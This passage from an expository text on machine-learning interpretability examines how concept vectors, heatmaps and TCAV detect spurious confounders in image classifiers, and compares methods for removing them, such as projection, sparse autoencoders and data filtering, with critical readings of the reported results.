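Real concept vectors mix properties in a similar way. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. For related concepts they recommend a relative vector, which replaces the random pictures with examples of the other concept. The user could compare the grey cubes with cubes in other colours, and the vector would again be (0, 1).

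The TCAV score also depends on the random examples. With the balanced grey examples, model A's product was exactly 0. If a new random sample contains 26% cubes instead of 25%, the vector tilts slightly away from cubes, every product becomes negative and the TCAV score is 0. With 24% cubes, the score is 1. A larger sample makes the tilt smaller, but the score still jumps between 0 and 1.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ random examples. Their experiments with images, tables, text and vision-language models matched this result. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling, which they attribute mainly to "borderline points", inputs whose product is close to zero. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs divides its variance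 by $s$. They therefore recommend splitting a fixed number of random examples across many runs with modest samples, rather than using them all in one run. For model A the average would be near 0.5, which would correctly suggest that grey has no consistent effect.

Averaging cannot correct a poor choice of concept examples. In a review of earlier work, Wenkmann and Garreau note that a concept's vector can also change with the layer, the pictures used to define the concept, and where the concept appears in them.

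### Models with planted confounders

To test whether explanations reveal a confounder, researchers need models known to rely on one. Adebayo and colleagues built such models to sort hand X-rays into five bone-age groups, grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, or recognise ten breeds of dog. The hand data included 12,282 training images and the knee data 5,778.

The researchers altered the training images of a single class. In one version, for example, every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group carried the hospital tag "MGH". Other versions had a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the added signal that the model did not assign to the altered class $j$. They then added the signal $s$ and measured how often the prediction changed to that class:

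$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

A model counted as defective if its score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and all classes. The score is a stronger check than a fall in test accuracy because it compares two predictions whose inputs differ only in the signal. The 0.85 threshold also means that the defective models relied heavily on the signal, so the experiment does not show how explanations perform when a model relies on a confounder only slightly.

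Adebayo and colleagues compared four kinds of heatmap: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. They used three measures, each based on a comparison between two maps:

- The detection measure compares the defective model's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
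- The cause-for-concern measure compares the defective model's map with a normal model's map for an image without the signal. A high value means that the defective model's map would not raise suspicion.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for an image containing the signal. A high value means that a normal model may appear to rely on the signal. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

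The comparison uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the three tasks. "Gradient methods" means plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Measure | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
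|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not reported | not reported |

When the image contained the tag, the defective models' maps marked it fairly well, and results for the stripes were similar. The maps did not reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew about it and used blurred images, because they bore little resemblance to a map that marks the background.

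The size of the blur result is somewhat uncertain. Another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays, under an undefined label that appears to refer to the same comparison. The text supports the lower values, which appear next to those for the other tasks.

The false-alarm results show that a highlighted tag does not prove a model relies on it. In the dog task, the plain gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag, so a viewer could not have used these maps to pick out the defective model. In the bone-age task, the defective models scored higher, by 0.09 to 0.21 depending on the method. Heatmaps also highlighted the cat and dog watermarks whether or not the network had learned them as a shortcut.

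### Would the maps have raised suspicion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. High values would support this, because they would mean that the defective model's maps resemble the normal model's on clean images. But for the tag, three of the four methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale.

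The tag may not have caused this difference, because two normal networks that start training from different random weights may also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have compared normal models with one another, but they report no such baseline. A similarity of 0.4 would be a sign of the defect, even in images without a tag, if two normal models typically had a similarity of 0.8, but it would reflect only the usual variation between networks if normal models also had a similarity of 0.4.

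Guided Backpropagation had higher values, 0.64 to 0.75. This was expected because in the randomisation tests it produced nearly the same map even for a network with random weights, so its maps should look alike for almost any two models.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that the engineer has only one network, so she cannot compare its maps with those of a normal one. She would have to notice something odd in the map of an untagged X-ray, where there is no tag to highlight. She would plausibly miss the problem, but the similarity values do not establish this.

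### TCAV with and without the right concept

For the bone-age models, Adebayo and colleagues defined six anatomical concepts, including the wrist and several finger joints. A radiologist labelled the images, and the researchers trained each concept's linear classifier 100 times. They then compared the TCAV scores of defective and normal models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

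TCAV revealed the defective models' reliance on the tag or the stripes when these were included as concepts, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur even when the blur was included. When the researchers tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between defective and normal models for any of the three signals. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but we can expect little difference because TCAV tests each concept separately, so the score for "wrist" need not reflect the network's use of a tag. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps because its tests correctly indicated that normal models did not rely on the added signals.

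To avoid choosing concepts by hand, researchers can let an algorithm cut images into segments and use these as candidates. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on their altered images. The tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the method was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### The user study

Similarity measures do not show what people would conclude from an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to assess dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to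 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Defective model, uninformed | Defective model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the defective models. Among the informed participants, only those shown TCAV scores rejected them, with a median of 2.

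SmoothGrad and TCAV did reduce uninformed participants' confidence in defective models. When these participants saw only predictions, they gave both normal and defective models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median stayed at 4 for normal models but fell to 3 for defective ones. A rating of 3 is still unlikely to stop a hospital from installing a model. The list of influential training images reduced confidence in both kinds of model equally.

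Telling people about spurious signals also made some of them doubt normal models. Informed participants with TCAV scores gave normal models a 3, one point lower than uninformed participants did. Both groups rated normal models one point higher than defective ones. The informed participants' rejection of the defective models may therefore reflect greater general caution as well as better use of the scores.

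Based on these results, Adebayo and colleagues advise that a developer who wants to confirm a suspected tag with heatmaps should use images that contain the tag and compute the maps for the class associated with it. With TCAV, the developer should define the tag as a concept and test it against that class. Both procedures require the developer to suspect the tag beforehand.

### Confounders that people cannot see

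Some confounders are invisible, so people are unlikely to suspect them. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the slight patterns left in a photograph's pixels by the camera's aperture, exposure time and focal length, and by software that sharpens, resizes or compresses the image. Since photographers tend to use different equipment and settings for different subjects, these patterns can predict what is in the picture. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

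Stojnić and colleagues first compared two versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured the association between class and JPEG compression with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. V was 0.047 in the smaller version and 0.067 in the larger. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions also differ in size and number of classes, so this comparison alone does not identify the cause of the greater sensitivity.

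Stojnić and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They recompressed the training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination at random to each class. Every image received its class's settings with probability $p$ and random settings otherwise. About 45 of the 1,000 classes shared each combination, so the settings could narrow down the class but not determine it. As $p$ increased, the networks became more accurate on test images compressed like the training images. Accuracy on the original test images did not fall noticeably at low values of $p$ but dropped at high ones, as usually happens when networks rely on a shortcut.

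Stojnić and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could predict the compression settings from the networks' activations. It performed close to chance level when $p$ was 0, and much better as $p$ rose. This test resembles the first half of TCAV and shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the information affected recognition, they classified test images by their nearest neighbours among labelled examples. The examples with the same compression as the test image belonged to the correct class in one condition and to the wrong classes in the other. The difference in accuracy between these conditions also grew with $p$.

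Training on images whose compression was linked to their class also made the networks better at detecting resizing, the make of the camera and the aperture. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel patterns in general. This may make the search easier, because a test for one kind of trace could reveal reliance on others. For example, the engineer could recompress her X-rays and see whether the grades change, even if she doesn't know which machine or program left the trace.

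In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues strengthened or weakened the natural link between camera settings and captions in sets of 6.4 million images. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link were again the most sensitive to camera settings. Changing the colours, blurring the images and converting some to grey during training reduced this sensitivity. These changes also raised one network's accuracy on drawings from 26.4% to 30.0%, although it had trained on photographs. The developers did not have to identify a particular confounder, but they had to decide that fine pixel detail was unnecessary, which may not be true of a medical scan.

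These experiments were possible because image files often record camera settings and anyone can recompress an image. They show how to test for confounders that people cannot see. Such tests would still miss a confounder that leaves no record and that nobody thinks to vary.

### Searching through hundreds of concepts

Another approach is to test a large vocabulary instead of a few suspected concepts. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, used 150 to 300 words for each model. They obtained the concept vectors from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and represents pictures and sentences in the same space. A sentence that mentions a concept is enough to produce its vector, so they did not need to collect example pictures. For other networks, one learned linear map translates activations into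 CLIP's space and another translates them back.

Their explanations are sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the predicted class when these concepts stay in the activations and all others in the vocabulary are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction while the other concepts stay. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it has the same effect.

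Suppose a network recognises a ship whenever it detects either a boat shape or water, and a picture contains both. Removing either concept alone changes nothing, so testing one concept at a time would wrongly suggest that both are unimportant. The abductive explanations are {boat} and {water}, because each is sufficient, and the contrastive explanation is {boat, water}. If the network instead requires both concepts, {boat, water} is the abductive explanation, and {boat} and {water} are the contrastive ones. Under the either-or rule, a user could see from the explanation {water} that the network might mistake an empty sea for a ship. TCAV does not distinguish these two rules, because it measures only whether a small step in each concept's direction raises the score.

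Finding such sets takes a lot of computation. A set is strictly sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every combination of the other concepts, and 300 concepts have $2^{300}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that putting a removed concept back never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they need to check only the case in which all the other concepts are absent. They offer experimental support for the assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the class. For example, "boat" alone might preserve the prediction, but putting back "road" without "water" might change it.

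Canizales and colleagues applied the method to three types of network and two data sets, one of animals and objects and one of satellite images. It often found hundreds of explanations for a single picture, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover every image in a group, such as all the correctly classified ships. To look for spurious concepts, they asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which words were relevant to each class. Many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant words. The most common included "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of crops, and a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships.

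"Water" in an explanation for ships suggests a familiar kind of shortcut, but "sausage" is harder to interpret. The network may respond to long, rounded shapes, or the vector for "sausage" may partly represent something else, as the vector for "grey" did when all the grey examples were cubes. Canizales and colleagues suggest that errors in the linear maps could explain why one type of network, VGG, had more implausible explanations than the others. They assessed how well the explanations generalised, how many images they covered, how long and plausible they were, and how much computing time they took. They did not test models with a planted confounder, so it is not known how often an irrelevant word corresponds to a real shortcut.

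The method also cannot report a concept that is missing from its vocabulary. A user could easily add "text" or "blurry background", but compression settings would be harder to add. Experiments by Stojnić and colleagues show that CLIP's activations contain information about these settings, but Canizales and colleagues obtain their vectors from sentences, and captions are unlikely to mention a photograph's JPEG quality.

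## Coloured patches beside skin lesions: removing a concept from a trained network

A network can keep using a confounder after researchers have identified it. In work on photographs of skin lesions, researchers have tried both to identify a confounder and to stop networks from using it. The image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) includes SONIC, a collection of benign lesions photographed with coloured calibration patches beside them. A network trained on the archive can learn to associate patches with benign lesions, which is dangerous if a patch appears next to a malignant one.

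Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) measured this danger in *S²COPE* using 29,967 ISIC images. Their classifier receives scores for how well each image matches short descriptions such as "orange circular marker". They inserted a patch into each malignant test image that the classifier had recognised correctly, and the classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. The patch must have caused these errors, because the two versions of each image were otherwise identical.

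A patch occupies its own pixels, so a person could mark it with a mask, as with the grey squares in Decoy-MNIST. But the patches vary in colour, and someone would have to outline them in thousands of photographs. If the developer can find a concept that represents the patches, that one concept can cover all of them.

### Finding the spurious concept

If the developer already suspects the patches, labelled examples are enough. They sort some images by whether a patch is present and fit a concept activation vector, as in TCAV. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative to the usual linear classifier, which is less sensitive to noise in the activations:

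$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector and $q$ is 1 for images with the confounder and 0 for the rest. For such a yes-or-no label, the formula gives the difference between two averages, the same calculation that gave the vector for "grey". All the examples should come from the same class. If the developer compared benign lesions with patches to malignant lesions without them, the vector would also contain the difference between benign and malignant.

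Without labels, the developer can look for groups of images that the network processes similarly. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for each image and clusters similar heatmaps. Images classified by their patch might form one cluster, and images classified by the lesion another. SpRAy can also use attributions from a deeper layer, where two properties that share pixels may be easier to separate. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a shortcut.

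Delzer and Bender found this difficult in practice. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. In a set of tissue images, the intended confounder was a colour cast that differed between hospitals, but SpRAy grouped images with a black bar across them. In a set of celebrity portraits, it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. These may be real confounders too, but they weren't the ones the researchers wanted to correct.

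Another approach splits the activations themselves into parts. In a method called CRAFT, the developer cuts images into small crops, passes them through the network and collects their activations as the rows of a table $A$. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if the vector for water is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for feathers is (0, 1, 2), a crop with activations (4, 3, 2) contains two units of water and one of feathers. No entry of $W$ or $U$ can be negative, so one concept cannot cancel another. This tends to produce parts that people can recognise. The algorithm does not name the concepts, so a person names each one by looking at the crops in which it is strongest.

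### A gradient probe for spurious concepts

Factorisation produces a list of concepts but doesn't show which are spurious. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the network's mistakes to rank these concepts. Their method needs images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the confounder.

Consider Waterbirds, the bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. If a network misses a waterbird, the bird itself is still in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably the water. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the water behind the bird is a likely cause. Vitry and colleagues therefore work out how the activations $a$ would have to change to correct each mistake. They take one step that reduces the loss $L$,

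$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the step size. The weights stay the same. They then compare which concepts are active in $a$ and in $a'$. For a given class, $E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the increase in the share of missed images in which the concept is active, and $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the decrease in that share among images wrongly assigned to the class. The bias score is their average:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\mathrm{FN}} + E_{\mathrm{FP}})$$

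Suppose the step raises the share of missed waterbirds with an active "sea" concept from 10% to 80%, and lowers the share among false waterbirds from 90% to 30%. The score is then (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept above 0.55 as spurious. On Waterbirds, background filled an average of more than 80% of the strongest crops for such concepts. Labels from a separate image classifier included "bamboo" for the landbird concepts and "wave" and "gray whale" for the waterbird concepts.

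The reasoning assumes that a missed waterbird shows its genuine features clearly. If its webbed feet are under water, correcting the mistake may add the concept "webbed feet", which would then get a high score even though it is genuine. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse. Although it runs without confounder labels, Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of concepts using data sets whose confounders they knew.

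### Removing a concept by projection

Once the developer has a vector for the unwanted concept, the most direct way to remove it is projection. Let $v$ be the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The projection subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v$$

For the activation $a = (2, 1)$ and the vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $a\cdot v$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $a$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $v$.

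Suppose the first number measures the irregular border of a lesion, a genuine sign of malignancy, and the second measures a coloured patch. The correct vector for the patch is (0, 1), and projecting it out would give (2, 0). The vector (0.6, 0.8) is tilted towards the border, just as the vector for "grey" was tilted when all the grey examples were cubes. Projecting it out therefore reduces the border signal from 2 to 0.8.

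The tilted projection does not even remove the patch. Let the malignancy score be the border value minus the patch value:

| | Activation | Score | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion without patch | (2, 0) | 2 | (1.28, −0.96) | 2.24 |
| Same lesion with patch | (2, 1) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 |

The patch lowered the score by 1 before the projection and still lowers it by 0.84 afterwards. Retraining the later layers could not solve the problem in this example, because adding a patch now changes the activations exactly as reducing the border signal by 0.75 does. Real layers have many more activations, and some of those may still differ between the two changes.

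Projection can cause damage even when the vector is measured perfectly. If the network itself represents the patch along (0.6, 0.8), projection removes the patch's effect completely, but it also changes the lesion without a patch from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96), reducing its border signal by more than a third. Delzer and Bender point out that projection preserves performance on clean images only if the genuine and confounding directions are approximately perpendicular, and that this may not hold in small data sets.

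The method they tested, P-ClArC, sets the component along $v$ to a typical value instead of zero:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v + (z\cdot v)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the confounder. Clean images thus keep roughly the component they had. The projection still applies to every image and class, so it cannot preserve a concept that misleads the network about one class but is genuine evidence for another.

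### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels and also offers a more selective way to remove them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the classifier, which stays unchanged. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of feature values $z$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat a$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d$$

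Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises active features, so only a few of possibly thousands are active for any one image. The columns of $W_d$ need a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the features smaller and the directions longer.

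The features have no names at first. A person, or a model that can process both images and text, proposes a name for each feature based on the images with the highest value for it. In M-CBM, a 2026 method described by Xiang and colleagues, a multimodal language model names the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each name is a hypothesis, since a feature called "coloured patch" may respond only to orange patches, or also to round moles. Researchers can test the name on new images with known labels by counting how many of the images that activate the feature contain a patch, and how many of the patches activate it.

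To switch off a feature, the developer sets its value to zero, decodes the altered list and passes the result to the rest of the classifier. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for an irregular border and (0.6, 0.8) for a patch. It can write the activation (2, 1) as 1.25 of each:

$$1.25\,(1,0) + 1.25\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1)$$

Switching off the patch feature leaves (1.25, 0), whereas projection along the same direction left (0.8, −0.6). A lesion without a patch has the activation (2, 0). Its patch feature is already zero, so switching it off changes nothing. This advantage over projection depends on the autoencoder having learned both directions correctly. If it had assigned the whole activation to a single feature, switching that feature off would also remove the border.

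Reconstruction is never perfect, and the sparsity term makes it slightly worse. If an activation contains an amount $t$ of a single feature, the autoencoder minimises $(t-z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best value is $z = t - \lambda/2$. With $t = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the feature value is 0.9. The developer can add the missing part, $a - \hat a$, back to the decoded activations so that the classifier doesn't lose other information, but this also restores 0.1 of the concept. Leaving out the missing part avoids this but loses whatever else the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A test of a removed feature should therefore include a run in which the activations pass through the autoencoder with no feature removed. Any change in the predictions in that run comes from poor reconstruction.

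### Worst-group accuracy

Overall accuracy can hide errors in small groups, such as waterbirds on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever combination of class and confounder has the lowest:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \frac{\text{correctly classified images in group } g}{\text{all images in group } g}$$

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the confounder. Vitry and colleagues used a test set with 9,767 women who are not blond but only 180 blond men. Their uncorrected network reached 95.3% accuracy overall but only 43.4% in the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

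Vitry and colleagues removed the concepts that their gradient probe marked as spurious from the last layer before the class scores. They subtracted each concept in proportion to its value in the factorisation, much like switching off a feature of a sparse autoencoder, and rescaled the result to its original length. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table shows percentages averaged over ten training runs.

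| Data set and treatment | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unchanged | 82.1 | 45.9 |
| Waterbirds, spurious concepts removed | 86.4 | 63.8 |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA, unchanged | 95.3 | 43.4 |
| CelebA, spurious concepts removed | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1 | 45.4 |

The Waterbirds result is fairly convincing, since removing random concepts did not help the worst group. On CelebA, the results of random removals varied by ±17.9 points between runs, so the comparison does not show whether the choice of concepts mattered. None of the CelebA concepts closely matched gender. Many showed hair, lips or eye make-up, which are related to gender but spread over the face. One concept marked as spurious for the class "blond" consisted of crops of long blond hair, so it probably contained genuine evidence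 for the class as well.

On coloured digits, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the probe. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network represented colour and shape along overlapping directions, so removing one damaged the other. Removing random concepts was even worse, which indicates that the probe had at least found concepts related to colour.

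They also applied the method to networks trained on digits whose colours did not predict the label. It still marked one or two concepts as spurious on average, and removing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. Running the method on a sound network may therefore make the network worse.

Methods that retrain the network with group labels do much better. For two such methods, Vitry and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies of around 91% to 93% on Waterbirds and 88% to 89% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figures come from a larger network than theirs, but the difference in size seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 30 points. Removing concepts has the advantage of working on an already trained network, without group labels or retraining.

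### Filtering the skin images and retraining

If the training data are available, the developer can remove the misleading images instead of changing the activations. Xiang and colleagues dealt with the coloured patches this way.

They first trained a vision-language model to produce useful descriptions of images. For each picture $x$, the model writes 16 descriptions. CLIP then scores each description $c$ by comparing its vector $t_c$ with the vector $v_x$ of the picture and the vectors of the other pictures in a batch:

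$$R(c,x) = \log\frac{\exp(t_c\cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. In a batch of four pictures, a description that fits all of them equally well scores log(1/4) ≈ −1.39, while one that fits only its own picture scores near 0. Training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. "Skin lesion" would score badly in a batch of skin images, but "orange circular marker" could score well because it separates some images from the rest.

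Xiang and colleagues trained the model only on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it unchanged to the skin images. Its descriptions included "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture", although it had been given no information about the patches. These descriptions could make a person reading the list suspicious. However, Xiang and colleagues do not report whether the vision-language model would have described the patches without the extra training.

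They did use labels to choose which images to remove. They grouped similar descriptions into clusters, ranked the clusters by how well they identified images from the SONIC collection, and used the ten best as a patch detector. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% contained a patch (its precision), and it found 83.4% of the images with patches (its recall). The researchers removed the 6,463 flagged training images and retrained the classifier on the rest. After retraining, inserting a patch caused the classifier to misclassify 59.9% of malignant images, down from 74.9%.

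The improvement is modest, since a patch still causes the classifier to misclassify most of the malignant lesions it would otherwise recognise. This may be partly because the detector missed some images with patches. If the detector's precision and recall apply to the training set, that set contained about 7,400 images with patches, and about 1,200 of them remained after filtering. That would be enough to teach the classifier that patches indicate a benign lesion.

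Filtering also provides no examples of malignant lesions with patches. If the detector had found every patch, the classifier would not have learned to associate patches with "benign", but it would also have had no training in ignoring them. Training on malignant images with inserted patches could teach it to ignore them, as training on recoloured digits does for ColorMNIST.

The drop from 74.9% to 59.9% may have another cause. SONIC contains only benign lesions, so removing its images reduces the share of benign examples in the training data. A classifier trained on the remaining images may predict "malignant" more readily, with or without a patch, and would then make fewer errors on patched malignant images. Xiang and colleagues could have checked this by removing an equal number of benign images without patches, but they report neither this control nor how the filtering affected accuracy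 on benign lesions. They also calculated each classifier's error rate only on the images it had recognised before the insertion, so the two percentages may refer to slightly different sets of images.

The choice between projection and filtering depends partly on what data the developer has and whether they can retrain the network. Projection needs a good concept vector but no training data beyond the examples used to find it. Filtering avoids the damage that projection causes when directions overlap, but it requires the training set and retraining. It also fails if almost every example of a class contains the confounder, because too few examples would remain.

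### Comparing methods of correction

Few studies test several corrections on the same networks. Delzer and Bender did so under difficult conditions. For most of their tests they had just 800 training images, and the link between class and confounder held for 98% of the images in at least one class. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. They compared five methods:

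- Last-layer retraining (DFR) adjusts only the final layer, using equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high loss.
- Projection (P-ClArC) removes the concept vector. Delzer and Bender also let the network train further after the projection.
- The concept penalty (RR-ClArC) retrains the network with an additional loss term, the squared product of the gradient and the concept vector. It resembles the penalty that Ross and colleagues put on masked pixels, but it applies to a concept.
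- Counterfactual distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when the first four methods had correct group labels. It covers the version of each data set in which the confounder is linked equally strongly to both classes, and the original follicle images.

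| Task and confounder | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces; watermark opacity | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
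| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Projection worked well for the colour cast but hardly at all for gender. This fits the example with overlapping directions, since a colour cast is a simple change to the whole image, while gender involves many facial features that one vector may not capture. The penalty on the same kind of concept vector did better than projection in four of the five rows and equally well in the fifth. Projection deletes part of the network's activations, whereas the penalty lets the network learn a new solution.

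Counterfactual distillation achieved the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests that Delzer and Bender ran. It needs no group labels, but it does need a reliable teacher. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the misleading link, used in place of a human expert. The other methods had no teacher. Last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on new images, but Delzer and Bender had so few that they reused old ones, most of which the network already classified correctly. The follicle row is less precise than it appears because the smallest group had 117 images in total, 93 of them for training, so its test accuracy rests on perhaps a dozen images.

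Results were usually worse when the group labels came from SpRAy. In the other version of the tissue data, projection with correct labels raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 65.3%, but projection with SpRAy labels lowered it to 32.2%. For four of the nine data sets, SpRAy produced no usable labels. A developer who does not know the confounder in advance may therefore be unable to get the vector that projection needs.

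### Cues that remain in use after their removal

Even a precise removal may come too late in the network's computation. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested the effect of removing a visual cue from the place where it entered the network. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object are confounders.

For each picture they made a copy without the cue, for example the same bird with a different background. The network processed both. At a chosen layer, Wang and Lu replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free copy, and let the network finish its computation. They measured how much of the cue's effect on the class score $s$ this undid:

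$$W = \frac{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{replaced}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{cue-free}}}$$

Suppose the score is 5 with the cue and 3 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score to 3.2, then $W$ = 1.8/2 = 0.9, and the replacement has removed most of the cue's effect. If replacing them at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.8, $W$ is 0.1.

In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the data set and network, $W$ dropped to a low value and stayed there for several layers. The drop typically came about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had spread to other locations, so the network went on using that information although the cue's original location no longer contained it. The best corrective replacement made before the drop gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best one made after it.

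Some of this follows from the design of the networks. Convolution and attention both move information between locations. One network was a vision transformer, which normally computes its class scores from a single global token. Wang and Lu's replacement leaves that token unchanged, so replacing at the very end cannot affect the scores. The result for the other network, a ResNet-50, is more informative because a ResNet-50 averages over all locations before the final layer. There, too, the drop came after about 61% to 66% of the layers.

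Wang and Lu then trained a correction that chooses a layer for each image and reconstructs what the activations would be without the cue. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.0% for Group DRO, but it requires a mask of the cue for every test image. Vitry and colleagues' uncorrected networks started at 45.9% on the same data set, so the gains in the two studies are not directly comparable.

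Wang and Lu also report how much of the cue's effect on the predictions remained after each correction, which was 0.14 for their method and 0.64 for Group DRO. If these figures are right, a network can do well in its worst group and still depend heavily on the cue. The comparison is doubtful, however, because they report 0.89 for an uncorrected network, which by their definition should be exactly 1.

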